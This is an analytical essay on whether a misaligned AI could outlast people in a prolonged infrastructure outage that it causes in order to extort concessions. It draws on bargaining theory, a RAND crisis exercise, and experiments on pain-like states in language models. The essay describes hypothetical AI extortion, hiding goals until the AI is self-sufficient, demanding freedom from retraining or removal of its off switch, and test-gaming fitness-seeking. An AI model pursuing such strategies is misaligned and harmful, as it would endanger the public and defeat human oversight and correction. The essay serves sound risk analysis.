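# Whether indifference to pain would let a misaligned AI tolerate long outages

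## Why might an AI seem able to outlast people in a long outage?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Writers on AI risk have long asked how such a system might gain power over people, and one route they discuss is control of infrastructure, such as electrical grids, water, transport, payment and communication networks. An AI that could switch these off, or stop engineers from switching them back on, would have bargaining power. It might withhold electricity until people gave it more computing hardware or promised that nobody would retrain it. An outage crisis here means a long failure of power, networks or other infrastructure that an AI causes or prolongs to gain concessions.

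Once an AI has made its demand, both sides wait. People lose heating, refrigeration, wages and hospital care, and the losses grow each week. They concede if they reach their limit before the AI does; otherwise the AI restores service for less than it asked, or for nothing. The outcome therefore depends largely on which side can hold out longer. The quick argument that the AI can do so rests on the no-cost premise, which is that a machine loses nothing by waiting because it feels no hunger, cold or fear. If the premise is true, people cannot outlast the AI.

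No crisis of this kind has happened. People speculated about something like it in November 2026, after Microsoft's workplace services failed worldwide for more than 24 hours and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News an unnamed technology contact suspected "superintelligence". IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reported that Microsoft traced its failure to a software defect, that the FAA's first findings pointed to overloaded telecommunications equipment, and that neither found any sign of AI involvement. The nearest real event is probably the one described in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026), in which OpenAI models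 being tested broke into another company's systems to find the test answers, which is cheating rather than extortion.

Some researchers object even to the word "rogue" for such models. Sceptics in Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) note that the systems were working toward goals that people had set. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test scenario of small-scale extortion, in which a model short of computing resources withholds an organisation's data and asks for wider access in return. The scenario describes behaviour for testers to look for and is not evidence that a model has done this. The AI in an outage crisis, which would have its own goals and be able to plan and bargain for them, remains hypothetical.

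### The no-cost premise

The idea that an AI could outlast people in a long outage grew out of comparisons between machines and human bodies. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) listed among the advantages of AI systems their ability to process thousands of inputs at once without sleeping or losing willpower. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that an AI can never have an authentic biological experience of pain or fear, and so has "no skin in the game". That paper is about ethics and concludes that a moral system built without feeling would be unreliable. But the phrase is easy to apply to bargaining, where a party with nothing at stake has no reason to settle.

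An AI without feelings could still be a capable opponent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about AI safety, argues in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI* that a system can be very good at solving problems without being conscious. People disagree about whether any AI could suffer, but the premise that an outage wouldn't harm the AI requires only that an AI that doesn't suffer is possible. Indifference to pain means having no suffering, fear or fatigue that would push an agent to end a crisis. Assuming complete indifference gives the premise its strongest form.

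A legal version of the idea is closer to bargaining. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) considered what would happen if people put AI systems in charge of companies, which existing corporate law may already allow. He called such entities "effectively immortal" and more flexible than living things in their needs for energy, temperature and storage, and noted that they can't be imprisoned or executed. He also quoted the legal scholar LoPucki, who observed that people who use an organisation to attempt a coup risk their own lives, while an algorithm in charge of the same organisation would "risk nothing but the resources" it spends on planning and carrying out the attempt.

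That is very nearly the no-cost premise, except for the resources, which may be trivial for a single quick act but could be most of what the AI has in a crisis that lasts months. LoPucki was also asking what threats a court or police force could make, and an entity that no court can punish may still run on a computer that somebody can unplug.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that, unlike people, a digital superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) has no natural lifespan, because somebody can back it up. The same paper gives a reason why such an AI might still dislike a long outage. Even if it could do every job better than people can, it would probably gain by leaving some of the work to them, because time spent on their tasks would be time away from tasks that only it can do. Economists call this comparative advantage. An outage that idles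 factories and their workers also removes that gain, even if the AI has a backup copy.

### Waiting before a conflict and waiting during one

The strongest case for a patient AI comes from Yampolskiy's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He suggests that a highly advanced AI might be "functionally immortal" and might experience time differently from people, so even decades could seem unimportant to it. He adds that biologists and behavioural economists often treat the ability to delay gratification as a mark of intelligence. A clever enough adversary would therefore hold back rather than attempt the sudden takeover people usually imagine. It would gather resources, earn trust, and work its way into telecommunications, energy grids, finance, health care and supply chains until people could not do without it. By the time it moved against them, he argues, they would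 be almost unable to resist.

This is a serious argument, but it concerns an AI that waits while people maintain its infrastructure, which is different from waiting through an outage. In Yampolskiy's scenario, the AI waits for decades and nobody knows that a conflict is coming. People gladly keep the power stations running, replace failed servers and build new data centres because the AI is useful to them, so the delay benefits the AI. He says the AI can do this with "little risk to itself". In Futurism's *Doomer Debate*, he describes an AI that slowly becomes more useful until people surrender control "without ever voting on it", a story that involves no outage. In a September interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he again worried about concealment, namely what AI systems might already be doing that nobody has noticed.

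An AI that starts an outage crisis gives up its concealment. People then know they have an opponent, and they have good reason to stop maintaining its machines and start looking for them. The outage may also disrupt the industries that supply the AI with electricity and parts. So the AI could consistently regard one month of open crisis as much worse for it than thirty quiet years.

Other writers who imagine a patient AI also have it wait before the conflict begins. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI weaker than humanity would benefit from hiding its goals, and that it might want to stop depending on people so that they could not shut it off. Any deal it made with them would probably last only until it had the means to take over. On this account, the AI waits because it still needs people, so an early open conflict would harm it. It waits for something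 like self-sufficiency, meaning enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human labour. According to the LessWrong forum post *the rational king*, the most dangerous mind "would wait precisely as long as waiting remained optimal". An agent following this rule must compare what it gains and loses by waiting.

An agent's cost of delay is the expected goal achievement it loses for each unit of time that a crisis lasts. An agent can have this cost without feeling anything. Its cost tolerance is the longest crisis it would accept rather than concede, given its cost of delay and what it stands to win. Two quantities that affect the cost of delay are easy to confuse. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. The hazard rate is the chance per period that the agent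 permanently loses its ability to pursue its goals.

Yampolskiy's essay is mostly about the discount factor, which is very close to 1 for an agent that cares about next century almost as much as about this afternoon. His AI also has a low hazard rate, but that depends on secrecy and human goodwill, and an immortal agent would not automatically keep either after turning off the power.

The no-cost premise combines two claims. The first is that an AI indifferent to pain loses nothing by waiting. The second is that an agent that loses nothing by waiting will tolerate a delay of any length. The second claim is sound, since any prize would justify any wait for such an agent, but the first is doubtful.

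Bargaining also depends on what each side would have if no agreement were reached, which theorists call the disagreement point. In the standard solution, developed by the mathematician John Nash, the two sides divide the gains based on how much each improves on that point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this theory to people and AI. In its model, people affect the AI both through what they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the countermeasures they can take against it. The AI's disagreement point is then whatever it can still achieve once the supplies stop and the countermeasures begin, which may be much worse than an undisturbed pause.

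### How people might respond: the RAND exercise

There is no real case to study, so the closest substitute is a tabletop exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which the US research organisation RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the President in a crisis, in a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future.

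In the first of the exercise's two turns, players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. There were similar reports from abroad, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second turn was set a week later. By then investigators had blamed AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

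The players spent most of the discussion on who was responsible. Those who suspected China of the attack wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had already spread so far. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, faster analysis of AI models, and a response plan written before the crisis.

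Rather than wait, the players in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, though they doubted that the government could do this well. Players in every run also looked for ways to strike back at the AI, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs that included the role of the public, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others replied that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

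The exercise is weak evidence about endurance. The AI makes no demands and does not communicate, so it has no bargain to hold out for, and one week of game time is too short to show which side would last for months. The scenario's designers also decided in advance how far the AI had spread. The exercise is more useful on how officials might behave. It suggests that they would cause some of the outages themselves, with the AI's computers among the targets. An AI that wanted concessions would also have to reveal itself, and would then lose the benefit of the confusion over blame that hampered the players at the start.

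### Where the AI's computers are

The word "outage" hides a difference that changes the whole calculation, because the AI's own computers may or may not have power.

In the outside case, a region loses power while the AI runs in data centres on another grid, perhaps in another country. The AI can still follow events, respond to offers and continue its other projects. The outage does little to it directly, and most of the risk it faces comes from how people respond.

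In the reserve case, the AI's computers are inside the outage and run on batteries, generators and stored fuel. The AI can still think and negotiate, but doing so uses up a limited supply of energy. How long that supply lasts depends on hardware and deliveries, not on the AI's temperament.

In the stored-weights case, the computers are off and only the AI's weights remain, the stored numbers from which a trained model can be run again. Copies might be kept in several places, and LoPucki noted that an entity with copies in three jurisdictions survives the seizure of one. Because nothing is running, nothing could get bored or frightened, and a year in storage would be no harder on the AI than a night. But a stored model also cannot bargain, check whether people have kept a promise, notice that someone has found one of the copies, or call off the crisis. A person or another machine has to restart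 it.

An AI could pass through all of these conditions in one crisis, for instance if people cut its outside power and its generators then ran dry, and different copies could be in different conditions at the same moment. The no-cost premise is appealing partly because it blends these conditions. It combines the effortless waiting of the stored-weights case with the continued pressure of the outside case, in which the AI's machines are running and people can go after them.

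## What counts as a cost for an agent that feels no pain?

Suffering and cost are different, so an AI that cannot suffer may still have something to lose by waiting, contrary to the no-cost premise. A company feels nothing when its workers go on strike, but it loses sales each day the factory stands idle, and it usually settles once its managers expect further delay to cost more than the pay rise. A hunger striker may turn down every offer despite great suffering, because giving in would mean abandoning a cause that matters more to him than food.

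The cost that matters in bargaining is how much goal achievement the AI loses through delay. Suppose an AI wants to run as many physics simulations as possible. If an outage idles half its computers for a month, the AI finishes fewer simulations that month, so it has a reason to end the outage even though it does not mind waiting. How much of the loss is permanent depends on the goal and on whether the AI can catch up later.

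Pain affects human bargaining in two ways. People count it as a loss in itself, and it can push them into concessions they had good reason to refuse. An AI indifferent to pain would have neither problem. This is an advantage, because an opponent that never gets tired or frightened will make fewer concessions by mistake. But the AI would still incur the other losses that delay causes.

Human suffering is also a poor guide to when people would give in. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory of war, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note that pride, ideology or a dispute over a sacred place can leave no compromise that both sides prefer to fighting. Some people would probably refuse any deal with an AI extortionist for similar reasons, however cold their homes were.

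### The war of attrition

The biologist John Maynard Smith published the simplest model of a waiting contest in 1974, to explain how animals settle disputes without fighting. As Nalebuff and Riley (1985) summarise his model, two contestants value a prize equally, and the cost of competing grows as the contest goes on. The first to leave gets nothing, and both bear the cost of the time they spent.

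In an outage crisis, let V be a side's stake, meaning the gap between what it gets if it wins and what it gets if it concedes. Let c be what it loses each day, in the same units. A side that waits t days loses c × t, so a wait is worth planning only if c × t is less than V, which puts the limit at V/c days. An AI with a stake of 100 and a loss of 0.5 a day would accept up to 200 days, or up to 20 days if it lost 5 a day. An AI that expected people to delete it after it conceded would have a much larger stake and so a longer limit.

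The limit applies when the AI knows in advance how long the wait will be. In a real crisis it would not know, and its past losses should not affect its choice, since it cannot recover them either way. Suppose the AI has waited 150 days and lost 75. If it now expects people to give in within a month, it should keep waiting, because it would lose 15 more over 30 days and winning is worth 100. A crisis can therefore run past both sides' limits if each keeps expecting the other to give in soon.

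Suppose that people also have a stake of 100 but lose 5 a day, ten times as much as the AI. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has one in which people give in at once, as their higher losses would suggest, and another in which the AI gives in at once because it believes that people never will.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side gives in at random with a fixed chance per day. For this to be stable, each side must be indifferent between quitting now and waiting one more day, so each side's daily rate of giving in must equal the other side's ratio of c to V. Waiting a day lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5, and the AI gains 100 if people give in, so people must give in at a rate of 0.5/100, or 0.5% a day. Waiting a day lowers people's payoff by 5, so the AI must give in at a rate of 5/100, or 5%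 a day.

The AI therefore gives in ten times as fast as its opponent and loses about 91% of these contests, even though delay does it only a tenth as much harm. The average contest lasts 18 days, and each side's expected losses from delay equal its expected winnings.

Many theorists find this implausible, and the mixed equilibrium is also fragile. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) shows that it disappears if the payoffs from fighting vary randomly over time and the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting, even if the variation and the difference are both tiny. An outage crisis would surely have both features, since daily losses would fluctuate and an AI's payoff from conceding would be quite different from a government's.

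That still leaves the question of who gives in. Nalebuff and Riley studied contests in which each side has private information, and found many possible equilibria in which the two sides behave very differently. Even a visible difference that doesn't affect payoffs can support such an equilibrium. In an outage crisis, one such difference is that one side is a machine. If everybody believed that machines never give in, people might concede early, and the AI would win even if delay was costing it a great deal. The premise that delay costs the AI nothing could therefore help it even if the premise is false.

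In 2000, the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found a way to choose among the equilibria. They supposed that each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it would never accept less than its demand. A side that was likely to give in but hasn't starts to look stubborn, and this reputation grows faster the higher its expected rate of giving in.

Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The AI should give in at a rate of 5% a day, so if it is still holding out after about 92 days, people can be sure that it is stubborn. People should give in at only 0.5% a day, so the AI would need about 921 days to be sure that they are stubborn. Because people would take longer to convince the AI, there is a 98% chance that they concede on the first day. To cancel the AI's advantage, the AI would have to think there was a 63% chance that people were stubborn.

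The table shows the same calculations for an AI with higher costs. People lose 5 a day throughout, and both sides have a stake of 100.

| AI's loss per day | AI's limit (V/c) | Chance that the AI gives in first in the mixed equilibrium | Outcome if each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 days | 91% | People concede at once with probability 98% |
| 5 | 20 days | 50% | Neither side concedes at once |
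| 10 | 10 days | 33% | The AI concedes at once with probability 90% |

Abreu and Gul's result strongly supports the worry about a patient AI, because it implies that an AI that loses little by waiting wins almost immediately. But this advantage depends entirely on c and V, so the AI in the last row would probably give in on the first day even if it were completely indifferent to pain.

### Making offers

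In the war of attrition, one side gets everything, but real negotiators can divide what they are bargaining over. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how they would divide it if they took turns making offers. In his model, two sides bargain over something worth 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one period later, when any given split is worth less to both.

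Let d1 be the discount factor of the side that makes the first offer and d2 that of the other side. The responder will accept any share worth at least as much as waiting a period and making its own offer. If x1 is what the first side gets when it proposes and x2 is what the second side gets when it proposes, then x1 = 1 − d2·x2 and, by the same reasoning, x2 = 1 − d1·x1. Solving the two equations gives the first side a share of

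(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

With discount factors of 0.99 for the AI and 0.90 for people, the AI gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92%. Going first matters little, since the AI would still get about 91% if people made the first offer. The AI's patience matters much more. If its discount factor fell to 0.90, its share as first proposer would drop to 53%, and at 0.80 to 36%. An AI without feelings could have any of these discount factors.

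Rubinstein also considered a version in which each side loses a fixed amount per round. In that version, the side with the smaller loss gets everything or nearly everything, even if the losses differ only slightly. So a small error in estimating the losses could reverse the predicted outcome.

In both versions the two sides agree on the first offer, because each can work out what would happen if they held out. The patient side gains from the threat of delay, but no long outage takes place. A crisis that lasts for months therefore needs some further cause, such as uncertainty or distrust.

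### Why the two sides might fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats war as a lottery over a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot to each side. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is then better for both than war, even if neither side feels anything. An outage crisis fits the model if the destroyed part stands for the electricity, production and hardware that both sides lose.

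A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each puts its own chances at 70%. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both 56%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between AIs and people. They have never fought a war to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into odds of victory. Some people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain.

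Distrust is his other main cause. If an AI is growing more powerful, people may doubt that it will keep today's bargain once it can get better terms. Some concessions would make this worse. If an AI persuaded people to remove its off switch, it would be stronger in the next dispute, and even a partial concession would give it some more power. The same problem would arise if an AI used an outage to demand freedom from retraining, because people would have to weaken themselves to restore electricity.

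Goldstein adds that human enemies often limit their wars through mutual restraint, such as sparing each other's civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return, so the two sides could find it hard to agree even on keeping hospitals running during an outage. His argument covers AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks the bargaining model is no longer useful when one side is vastly stronger.

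His lottery takes place all at once, so it doesn't show how long a conflict would last. Baliga and Sjöström find that the kind of secret matters. If both sides know the balance of power and the only secret is how much fighting would cost each of them, a split in proportion to strength is acceptable to everyone. Theory also suggests that if only costs are secret and the two sides keep negotiating as they fight, they should settle quickly.

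When one side doesn't know how strong the other is, fighting may have to go on for a long time before it believes its opponent is strong. A strong side wants a generous offer, but if a few days of resistance were enough to get one, a weak side would resist that long too. This suggests that an outage would last longer if people were unsure whether the AI could keep the grid down than if they were unsure only about its patience.

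### Why a claim of indifference proves little

If an AI says, with complete honesty, that it cannot suffer and will wait for as long as it takes, people still don't know how much it loses by waiting. An AI that feels nothing may be losing 0.5 units a day or 10.

The other problem is that an impatient AI would also claim to be indifferent. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that the AI is patient. If patient and impatient AIs are equally likely to claim indifference, the claim should leave that estimate at 30%. If every patient AI would make the claim and 90% of impatient ones would, the estimate should rise only to 32%. Goldstein similarly argues that each side in a war has a reason to exaggerate its chances of winning, and that people's uncertainty about AI capabilities could make bluffing unusually effective. An AI has much the same incentive to exaggerate its patience. Governments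 have a similar incentive, and would no doubt announce that they never pay extortionists.

Even expensive gestures can mislead. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which one side privately knows how much a war would harm it. A side that would be badly harmed sometimes buys weapons anyway, hoping that its opponent will think it has little to fear from war and make a generous offer. The opponent sometimes suspects a bluff and refuses, and if it has guessed wrong, the result is war. If rivals will buy weapons to look tough, a statement that takes no effort to produce should be treated as very weak evidence.

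Refusing to answer is not much more informative. In another model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, a country refuses weapons inspections whether or not it has the weapons, because doubt protects it when it has none. An AI might likewise refuse to disclose how much fuel its generators had left, whether the tanks were full or nearly empty.

The best evidence that an AI is patient is that it holds out longer than an impatient AI would. By day 10 of an outage, an AI that could win 100 and loses 10 a day will have lost as much as it could win. If it is still holding out on day 30, people have some reason to think that it is losing less or could win more than they had assumed, though it may have kept expecting them to give in. People have to endure the outage themselves to get this evidence, so studying the AI's computers, power supply and dependence on human workers may be a less harmful way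 to learn about its patience.

### What people can do to the AI

Goldstein's model reduces the two sides' strength to odds of victory. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* instead gives separate values to the two kinds of human leverage, supplies and countermeasures. Its author, Aydin Mohseni, measures the AI's gains and losses by how much output it gets toward its goal, and makes no claim about the AI's inner states.

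The AI's independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour and institutions. It ranges from 0, if the AI depends on people completely, to 1, if it does not need them. The AI's cost of conflict, γ (gamma), is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full human cooperation.

Take an AI that does not care about people. If it makes a deal that gives them a share x of all resources, and that share is enough to keep them working, it gets 1 − x of its maximum output. If there is no deal, it gets θ − γ. It therefore prefers the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Let x_h be the share that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get it from such an AI only if

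x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

For example, an AI with θ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1 would give up at most 30% of resources to avoid a conflict. If people need at least 25%, a deal is possible. If γ falls to 0.02, the AI would give up at most 22%, which is less than people need.

In this model, Mohseni includes patience in the AI's bargaining power, along with speed and the ability to make commitments. Bargaining power affects where a deal falls within the range both sides would accept, while θ and γ determine how much the AI would give up to get a deal at all. An AI could have unlimited patience and still depend on people for four-fifths of its output.

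Mohseni argues that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, partly because a more capable AI will need people less. The other reason is that γ is a fraction of the output the AI could produce, so the same attack matters less to a stronger AI. If people can destroy 10 units of output, that is 10% of the total for an AI that could produce 100 units and 1% for an AI that could produce 1,000.

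This holds only if the damage people can do grows more slowly than the AI's output, which Mohseni explicitly assumes but does not prove. An outage crisis gives some reason to doubt it, because switching off a tenth of the AI's computers removes roughly a tenth of its output, however large that output is. The assumption is more convincing for an AI that became powerful by spreading to places people cannot reach, or for damage of a fixed size, such as the destruction of one building.

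People could also lose leverage by competing with one another. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same input from several similar groups, they undercut each other until none of them gains from supplying it. A country that stopped selling chips to the AI would accomplish little if another country kept selling them.

The model does not include time and treats a failure of bargaining as one fixed loss, so the AI's cost tolerance cannot be converted into days. Converting it would require knowing how fast losses build up, which depends on practical matters such as spare parts and fuel.

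### Experiments on pain and choice in language models

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing language models behave as if pain were something to avoid. They told nine models to get as many points as possible in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In some versions, they added that choosing 3 would also cause the model momentary pain, and they varied how bad it would be. In others, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

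When no pain or pleasure was promised, all nine models chose 3 every time. Four of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, made at least one clear trade-off, in which most answers switched away from 3 once the promised pain or pleasure passed some level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level, which may result from safety measures that steer models away from harm.

Keeling and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the models feel pain. A model could have learned from human writing how strongly pain motivates people and then imitated them. Even if its representation of pain did motivate the model, it might do so without the model feeling anything.

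In a later study, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave a version of the same game to Google's Gemma-2-9B and found internal signals that distinguished pain from pleasure. Adjusting those signals changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3, so the signals affect the choice. Bianco and Shiller take no position on consciousness.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested models' choices without asking about pain. While a model processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", they added a pattern of activity associated with good or bad states. They then switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would prefer to continue in. Five of seven models tended to favour a zone paired with a good state and avoid one paired with a bad state, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was about as large when the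 text described another person's visit, so the models may have stored the state as a fact about the zone.

One model, OLMo-2-32B, could also remove the pattern. It did so on about 35% of turns when the pattern was strongly negative, compared with 4% to 5% when it was positive. On one of those turns it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Berg and Kaiser say their results do not establish that the models experience anything, but this turn is a small example of why a model's statements about its indifference may not predict what it does.

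A pain-like state may not push a model toward protecting itself. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified an internal direction associated with pain in 25 open models. When the researchers strengthened it in models from the Qwen 2.5 family, the models often pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos or the model's own weights, even when pressing brought no relief. The researchers think the state disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it made them try to escape. If that is right, an AI with something like pain could be a more erratic opponent in a crisis, but not necessarily one that settles sooner.

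*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), the experiment closest to an outage crisis, kept the points game but replaced pain with penalties that an AI might have reason to care about, such as reduced computing hardware, shutdown and deletion. It also included a version that offered free time as a reward. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The experiment also varied whether the game was ending or had more rounds to come, and the results did not fit a purely strategic player. The models therefore had no stable, measurable cost of delay to project onto a future AI. An agent able to plan and run a long outage would need much more consistent goals than these models showed, and those goals would also give it something definite to lose.

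## How much does delay alone cost?

Even an AI that was certain to survive an outage with its goals and abilities intact could lose something by waiting, because a late result may be worth less to it than the same result today. For some goals this loss is almost nothing, but for others a delay of a few weeks could take away everything the AI wanted. The risk that people will shut the AI down or retrain it while it waits adds to this loss.

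### Discounting a late payoff

Economists usually measure the effect of delay with exponential discounting, in which a payoff loses the same fraction of its value in every period of delay. *LLM economicus?* (2024), a study of economic choices by language models, traces the basic observation behind this to the 1830s and its first formal treatment in utility theory to Paul Samuelson in 1937. If r is the discount rate per period, the discount factor is d = 1/(1 + r), and a payoff X that arrives after t periods is worth X × d^t today.

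At a discount rate of 5% a year, the discount factor d is about 0.952. A six-month delay is half a period, so the payoff keeps 0.952^0.5, or 97.6%, of its value and loses about 2.4%. At 1% a day, a thirty-day delay leaves (1/1.01)^30, or 74%, of the value, a loss of about 26%.

The same formula gives the longest delay the AI should accept. Suppose the AI is sure to win if it holds out, but could settle today for half of what it would win. It should hold out only if d^t is greater than one half.

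| Discount rate | Value lost in 30 days | Value lost in six months | Longest wait to double the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.4% | 2.4% | 14 years |
| 50% a year | 3.3% | 18% | 1.7 years |
| 1% a day | 26% | 84% | 70 days |

A better offer makes the wait much shorter. If the AI could settle immediately for 90% of the prize, it would wait a little over two years for the full prize at a discount rate of 5% a year, and less than 11 days at 1% a day.

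People often discount hyperbolically instead, valuing a payoff of X that is t days away at X/(1 + kt), where k sets how steep the discounting is. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An agent that discounts this way can change its mind without learning anything new. If k is 0.013 a day, a typical figure for people, and the agent must choose between a settlement worth 70 today and a victory worth 100 in 60 days, it values the victory at 100/1.78, or 56, and settles. A year in advance, it values the same settlement at about 12 and the same victory at about 15, so it plans to hold out. A hyperbolic AI could therefore sincerely prepare for a long outage and then accept the first decent offer once the outage began, unless it had found a way to commit itself beforehand.

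### Goals on a cosmic scale

An AI might want to fill as much of the universe as possible with something it values, and care as much about a galaxy it reaches in a billion years as about one it reaches tomorrow. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined a human version of this goal and estimated what is lost while nobody uses the energy of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. If that energy ran computers that simulated human minds, each century of delay would lose the potential for about 10^38 human lives, or roughly 10^29 lives a second. If only biological people count, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

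These losses are large in absolute terms but tiny as a share of the total. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that the radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year, which puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Losing 1% would take 50 million years, and 20% would take about a billion.

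The fraction is what matters for the AI's decision. Let N be everything within reach, p the AI's chance of getting it after holding out for a year, and q its chance if it concedes now. Holding out is better if

p × N × (1 − 1/5,000,000,000) > q × N.

N is on both sides and cancels, so the result depends only on the proportion of galaxies the AI loses each year, whether that amounts to three galaxies or three trillion. If holding out would raise the AI's chance of success from 50% to 50.0001%, that would make up for about 10,000 years of delay. Ord makes the same point about human plans to settle space, where a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the project safer, by even one part in 5 billion.

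This AI comes closest to fitting the no-cost premise, but its patience has little to do with feeling no pain. It is patient because it wants something enormous that disappears very slowly. It must also discount future payoffs very little or not at all. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a payoff 500 years away is worth about one 40-billionth of the same payoff today, so an AI with that rate would have almost no interest in distant galaxies. Ord's figures also depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which most cosmologists expect but is not settled.

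Bostrom concluded that an agent with this kind of goal should worry about safety far more than speed. He calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay. By that reasoning, the length of an outage would matter much less to an AI than any added danger during it.

He reached a different answer for someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Those people will die of old age, so someone who cares only about them has to balance safety against speed. An AI with a goal about particular people or a particular company would likewise have less time than one with a goal about galaxies.

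### Goals with a deadline

Some goals can't be achieved after a certain date. Suppose an AI needs 20 days of computing to finish a project due in 50 days. It could lose 30 days to an outage and still get the full payoff, but a 31-day outage would make it miss the deadline and get none of it.

The AI would not know when the outage would end, so it would start to lose expected value before the spare time ran out. If it thought the outage was equally likely to end on any of the next 60 days, it would already have a 50% chance of missing its deadline. People who knew the deadline could stall, so the AI would have good reason to keep it secret and to settle early, while it still seems to be in no hurry.

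A deadline can also favour the AI. If it wants only to prevent something until a certain date, such as the date of a vote or a scheduled retraining, each day of disruption brings it closer to success. It might then prefer that the negotiations produce no agreement.

### Goals that add up day by day

An AI may instead want to produce as much as possible of something it makes continuously, like the AI in the previous section that wanted to run physics simulations. This goal fits the war of attrition best, because the AI loses roughly the same amount each day. If an outage idles half its computers for 30 days, it loses 15 days of output. That is 0.4% of the total for a ten-year project and 17% for a 90-day project.

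An AI could make up the work lost in an outage only if it had spare capacity. If its machines normally sat idle a third of the time, it could use those hours to work through the backlog afterwards, but if they normally ran all day, it would have no time to catch up.

An interruption reduces an AI's total output much more if the AI is growing. An AI with constant output that stops completely for six months of a ten-year project loses 5% of its total. Suppose instead that its output doubles every year because it keeps investing in more hardware, and the outage delays the whole schedule by six months. It then loses the final six months, when output would have been highest, and its total falls by about 29%. The growing AI loses more even if both have the same number of computers on the day the power fails.

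### Goals that end with the task

Many current misaligned behaviours look more like cheating on an exam than long-term planning. AI models sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or play down faults in their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that such behaviour increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeking AI might want a high score on its current task, training that reinforces each of its actions, or people to keep using it.

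Many of these goals are "myopic in calendar-time", meaning the AI does not care what happens years from now. For example, an AI might want only a high score on its current programming task. If an outage cancels the task, the AI loses everything it wanted, and new hardware next spring would not help. If the task is only suspended and later resumes with the same scoring, even a year's pause might not matter to it. Neither case gives it a reason to start an outage to win concessions months later.

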